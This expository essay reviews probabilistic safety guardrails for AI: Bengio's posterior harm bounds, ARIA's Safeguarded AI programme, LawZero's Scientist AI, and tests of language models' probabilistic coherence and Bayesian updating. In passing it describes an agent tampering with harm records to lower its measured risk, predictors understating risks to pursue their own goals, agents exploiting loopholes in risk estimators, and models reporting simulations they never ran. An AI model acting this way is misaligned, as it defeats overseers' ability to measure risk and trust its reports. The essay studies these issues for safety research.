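P(harm | i*) ≤ max over i of P(i | D) · P(harm | i) / (δ · P(i*))

This is the paper's Proposition 4.3. With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds at every time and for every action under consideration. The observations need not be independent.

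With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.1 for the true theory, the denominator is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. A theory with posterior 0.001 that predicts certain harm gives a value of 0.001/0.005 = 0.2. If no other theory gives a higher value, the true probability of harm is at most 20%, with 95% confidence. In an average weighted by posterior, this theory would add 0.1 percentage points to the estimated probability of harm.

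Other theories can easily give a larger value, though. One with posterior 0.9 that predicts harm with probability 1% gives 0.009/0.005 = 1.8, which is useless as an upper bound because no probability exceeds 1. Once a single theory has nearly all the posterior, the bound is about 200 times that theory's estimate of the probability of harm. For an action to be allowed under a 1% limit, that estimate would have to be below 1 in 20,000. The guardrail also needs a value for P(i*), the prior of a theory that nobody can identify, so in practice someone has to assume a minimum for it.

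Bengio and colleagues recommend a stronger version, Proposition 4.5. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is below δ · P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is kept at all times. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any kept theory predicts, so it can't exceed 1. In the example, with α just under 0.005, the theory with posterior 0.001 drops out, and the leading theory gives a bound of 0.01 instead of 1.8. But a theory with posterior 0.006 that predicts certain harm would stay in and raise the bound to 1.

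The paper's third result applies to independent observations from a fixed distribution and uses neither δ nor the prior. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does. The theorem gives no bound on how much data is enough, so the guarantee is asymptotic.

### When the true theory is not on the list

All three results assume that the true theory has a positive prior. If it doesn't, the model is misspecified, and the posterior may never converge. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with a positive prior are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of their posteriors follows a random walk, so each theory's posterior keeps moving between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. If only a theory with zero prior predicts some harm, the formula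 leaves that harm out.

Even a complete list may not be enough to determine what counts as harm. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs, and another describes when the records show harm. While the records are right, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. An agent could then lower its measured risk by tampering with the records. The stronger bound offers some protection because, if α is small enough, both theories stay on the short list until the records first fail. If the true theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

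### What an error in the posterior does to the bound

The theorems use exact posteriors, and Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how much the kind of error matters.

If every computed posterior is within a factor c of the truth, the bound is too, so multiplying it by c makes it safe again. ApproxMC's usual setting allows an error factor of 3.24 in a posterior, so a bound of 0.2 would have to rise to 0.65. With ApproxMC's ε set to 0.05, the bound would rise only to about 0.22.

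An absolute error is far more harmful. If each posterior may be off by 0.01, the bound has to grow by 0.01/0.005 = 2, which makes it useless whatever the theories predict. Limiting the increase to 0.01 requires posteriors accurate to 0.00005. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating even one posterior that precisely takes about 740 million independent draws from the exact posterior distribution. The stronger version is no more robust to such errors, since an error of 0.01 can drop a true theory with posterior 0.006 from the list.

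The hardness theorems rule out relative accuracy in general. Bengio and colleagues suggest amortized inference, but the correction that gravitational-wave astronomers apply to it needs a likelihood that a program can compute for every draw. A theory written in ordinary language doesn't come with one. Bengio and colleagues also say the agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The same danger arises when training lowers a network's estimated risk.

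### A test with exact posteriors

The paper's experiment avoids these errors by using only 1,024 theories. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options whose average rewards depend on a hidden string of ten bits. Each theory is one possible string, and all have the same prior. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an "explosion" ends the episode, so the most profitable options are also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each setting.

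With a prior of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, and any α above 1/1,024 gives no guarantee. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Values in between worked about as well as averaging over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

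Even a guardrail that used the true theory did badly when the risk limit was 10% per action. If each of 25 actions has a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The limit per action therefore has to be much lower than the acceptable overall risk.

### Safeguarded AI: from bounds to tools

The guardrail belongs to a broader approach that David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others described in *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024). The approach has three parts: a world model, a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks an AI system against both. The paper grades verifiers on a numbered scale by the strength of their guarantees.

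The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, built a programme on this approach. Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI* that an evaluation can reveal that a model is unsafe, but passing one gives little evidence about how the model handles prompts that nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of unsafe behavior that holds for every starting condition in an infinite family. A "gatekeeper" would enforce this limit by letting an AI system act only with a checkable proof that the system meets it in a mathematical model of its surroundings. Early targets included balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains.

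The first version of the thesis, from February 2024, called for sound bounds. A revision widened the machine-learning track to include systems that estimate conditional probabilities with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees," provided they used adversarial training (training on cases chosen to make the system fail). Dalrymple placed the widened track at levels V7 to V9 of the 2024 scale, a range that covers both these estimates and sound bounds. This was a large concession because a guardrail has to decide after a finite run, when an asymptotic guarantee doesn't limit how wrong the estimate can be.

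The machine-learning track never reached its main phase. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped choosing a team for it. Each frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that the agency would have selected no applicant. The programme would instead expand its mathematical tools, and a formally verified firewall was the leading candidate for a first demonstration.

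In May 2026 Nora Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the thesis. The £18 million intended for machine learning went to tools for writing, storing and checking proofs. The original plan was meant to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, and Ammann's second reason for the change was that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The new aim is to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The tools should still be able to express specifications that bound the probability of harm, but nobody in the programme is now assigned to train a system to estimate such probabilities.

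Critics had doubted from the start that anyone could build adequate world models. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof about a model doesn't cover mechanisms the model omits, and that an agent acting in the open world can cause harm through a great many mechanisms. ARIA's documents contain several responses. Each model covers one application, and human experts audit it. Where nobody knows an exact probability, the model can use a range, such as a transformer failing in 0.1% to 1% of years, which loosens the final bound but is easier to defend. Ammann adds monitoring during use, which compares incoming observations with the model and raises an alarm if they disagree.

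That answer works well for a power grid, where engineers know the equations and have decades of records, but it is much weaker for an agent that talks to people. Ranges help with quantities the model includes, and monitoring detects a missing mechanism only once it affects the data, which may be when the harm occurs. Neither the interview nor the new thesis gives this criticism as a reason for the change, but it applies least to software, because the code and its specification are themselves mathematical objects. In an earlier American project, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that carries a crew.

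### LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, is still pursuing the probability estimator that ARIA dropped. The main component of its design, called Scientist AI, is a predictor, a network that gives the probability that a statement is true. A capable predictor might develop goals of its own and understate risks to reach them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that suitable training makes this unlikely.

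The training data are first converted, so that a newspaper's report that a factory will close becomes a record that the newspaper said so on a certain date. The claim that the factory will close becomes a separate, hidden statement whose probability the predictor has to estimate. The predictor can thus learn what people say, including their threats and lies, without learning to say such things itself. The training objective is lowest when the predictor's answers equal the posterior given the data. Training never rewards or penalizes the predictor for what happens in the world after it answers.

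The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more compared with withholding it. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% increases them by about 1.1, the same as a rise from 50% to 75%. For rare harms, the increase depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two probabilities, so they must be computed with small relative error, as the 2024 bound also requires. Unlike that bound, the guardrail uses the averaged probability of harm and adds no margin for the possibility that the true theory currently looks implausible.

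The main theorem concerns dangerous predictors, those that would raise the risk of some specified harm by more than a chosen amount even behind the guardrail. It sorts all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

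P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R

The bound holds because the probability within each band is at most C · R, so the average over the bands is too. For example, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million.

The theorem assumes that a finite C exists, but it does not show that C or R is small. Bengio and colleagues say that the bound follows from the assumption about C by algebra alone, and that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. The bound's usefulness therefore depends on their informal arguments that both are small.

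They argue for a small R on the grounds that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that slowly damages the mental health of 100 users, over 100 critical turns each. If 1% of predictors misjudged any given turn, and the mistakes were independent, the share that misjudged all 10,000 turns would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence and that the number only gives a sense of scale.

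But mistakes may well share a cause. For example, a predictor might answer "one in 100,000" whenever the true posterior is between that and one in a thousand. It would then assign the same risk to releasing and withholding an answer that raises the risk tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. This single flaw would cause the same mistake on all 10,000 turns, yet reduce accuracy by less than 0.004 nats per question. If 1% of the predictors in a band had this flaw, R could be as high as 1%.

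The argument for a small C is that training never rewards harm, so it should not select for dangerous predictors. It could still favor them by accident if a shortcut that lowers the training loss also hides risks. R is also hard to test. Almost no network with random weights predicts well, so it is practically impossible to find the networks that R describes in the bands that matter by random sampling. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors, but acknowledge that such a search can only refute a claim that R is small, not confirm it.

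The theorem implies safety in the real world only under two further conditions. First, the data must reveal the hazard, because the theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior. Second, the small risks that the guardrail permits must not add up to a large one, which can happen even with perfect predictions. Suppose α is 0.1 and the system releases 100 answers, each raising the log-odds of a disaster by 0.09. If the increases add up, a risk of one in a million becomes 0.8%. The paper therefore assumes separately that the guardrail is adequate for the whole sequence of answers when the predictions are perfect.

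The paper also has a simpler result for readers who doubt the claims about C and R. If the predictor converges to the ideal posterior and the guardrail is adequate, the system is guaranteed to become safe, but only in the limit, and the convergence is itself an assumption.

Bengio and colleagues also say that their argument does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or computation. They exclude adversarial questions, agents built on top of the predictor, and several predictors that interact. They leave open how to define the harm, which they call a very difficult normative question.

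### Do language models give coherent probabilities?

Present-day language models can already attach probabilities to statements, so researchers can test how far they are from what such a guardrail needs. One requirement is coherence, which means that a model's answers to related questions fit together. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether they obey the law of total probability:

P(X) = sum over z of P(z) · P(X | z)

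In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model is given each source's track record. In separate conversations, it estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one of the sources is careful, and the probabilities of closure given that this source is careful and given that it is careless. The model's answers may violate the law of total probability, which the correct answers satisfy: 0.258 · 0.114 + 0.742 · 0.374 = 0.307.

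Potash gave seven models the same 1,590 prompts and measured the gap between the direct answer and the sum, in log-odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Some questions came in three wordings. That made it possible to separate random variation from persistent incoherence, which remains however one phrases the question. Every item has a known correct answer, so the table can also show the models' accuracy:

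| Model | Mean gap | Persistent incoherence | Mean error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

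The persistent part is statistically clear for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. It differs from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove it. Longer reasoning did not make a model more coherent, even when Potash compared different wordings of the same question. All the models did well when the prompt stated every number and the calculation was simple. The gaps were largest for claims with several parts and evidence described only in words, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

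A model's answers can be coherent without being accurate. A model that gave equal probabilities to all the possibilities for z and answered 50% to everything else would have a gap of zero on every item. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers agreed with one another to within 0.08 on average but missed the truth by 0.34, or about eight percentage points near 50%. Part of that error comes from how the model translates words such as "usually" into numbers.

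Incoherence is more informative, because when two answers to the same question disagree, at least one is wrong. In every model, larger gaps between the two answers went with larger errors, and answers with a gap above 0.5 had two to five times the error of those with a gap below 0.1. A guardrail could therefore use the gap as a warning even when the correct answer is unknown, but the gap alone doesn't identify which number to trust. On the items with large gaps, Gemini's sum was usually closer to the truth than its direct answer, while the reverse was usually true for Haiku and DeepSeek.

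The test also provides little evidence about rare harms. Potash kept only items whose correct answers lie between 10% and 90%, because coherence is trivial near 0% and 100%. Potash also treated any answer below 1% as 1%. The theory in the earlier example, with a posterior of 0.1%, would fall outside the 10% to 90% range.

### Do they update as Bayes' rule requires?

A guardrail must also revise its probabilities correctly as evidence arrives. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) first used bets to test whether models' probabilities were coherent. If a model gives one outcome 60% and the only alternative 50%, someone can sell it bets on both for a total of 1.10 that pay exactly 1, so the model loses whatever happens. They tried 30 such sets of bets on forecasts by three models. When the model gave each forecast in a separate conversation, more than half of the sets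 guaranteed a loss in almost every category. When it gave related forecasts in the same conversation, 10% did so for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A guardrail that handles each action in a fresh conversation may therefore give answers that aren't consistent with any single posterior.

They then tested updating in two games. In Twenty Questions, a model tries to identify an animal, and the researchers compare its beliefs with the result of applying Bayes' rule to its own estimates for each question. This checks only whether the model is consistent with itself. In ProteinWorld, the model uses up to six experiments to work out which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. The prompt contains the prior and all the probability distributions, so there is a correct posterior to compare with the model's beliefs.

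Without written reasoning, all five models tested did badly at both games, ProteinWorld and Twenty Questions. By the end, they gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian player did. With reasoning, the three models that support it came close to the exact posterior in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal player. In Twenty Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions.

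In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the likelihood has no closed form. Models without tools identified the need for a simulation, but often reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation, and its posterior nearly matched the reference. So even a model from 2025 could do the calculation with the right tool. But the prompt supplied the complete world model, the part that Dickson and other critics doubt anyone can build.

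LawZero plans to train a predictor toward the posterior, and a small experiment suggests that such training can work. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) compares two versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they must infer from earlier choices. One version learned from the recommendations of an exact Bayesian program, which are sometimes wrong because the program is still uncertain about the user's preferences. The other learned from the flights users actually chose. The first agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time and the second 69%, compared with 33% expected by chance.

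Tsvilodub and colleagues also extracted estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both networks. The first network's estimates were closer to the exact posterior, and copying them into the second network made its recommendations more Bayesian, though still not as good as the first's. When the first network's recommendation differed from the Bayesian program's, it was mostly the program's second choice, so the mistakes tended to be mild. The task is much smaller than a guardrail's, with at most 625 possible sets of preferences, and the true set is always among them.
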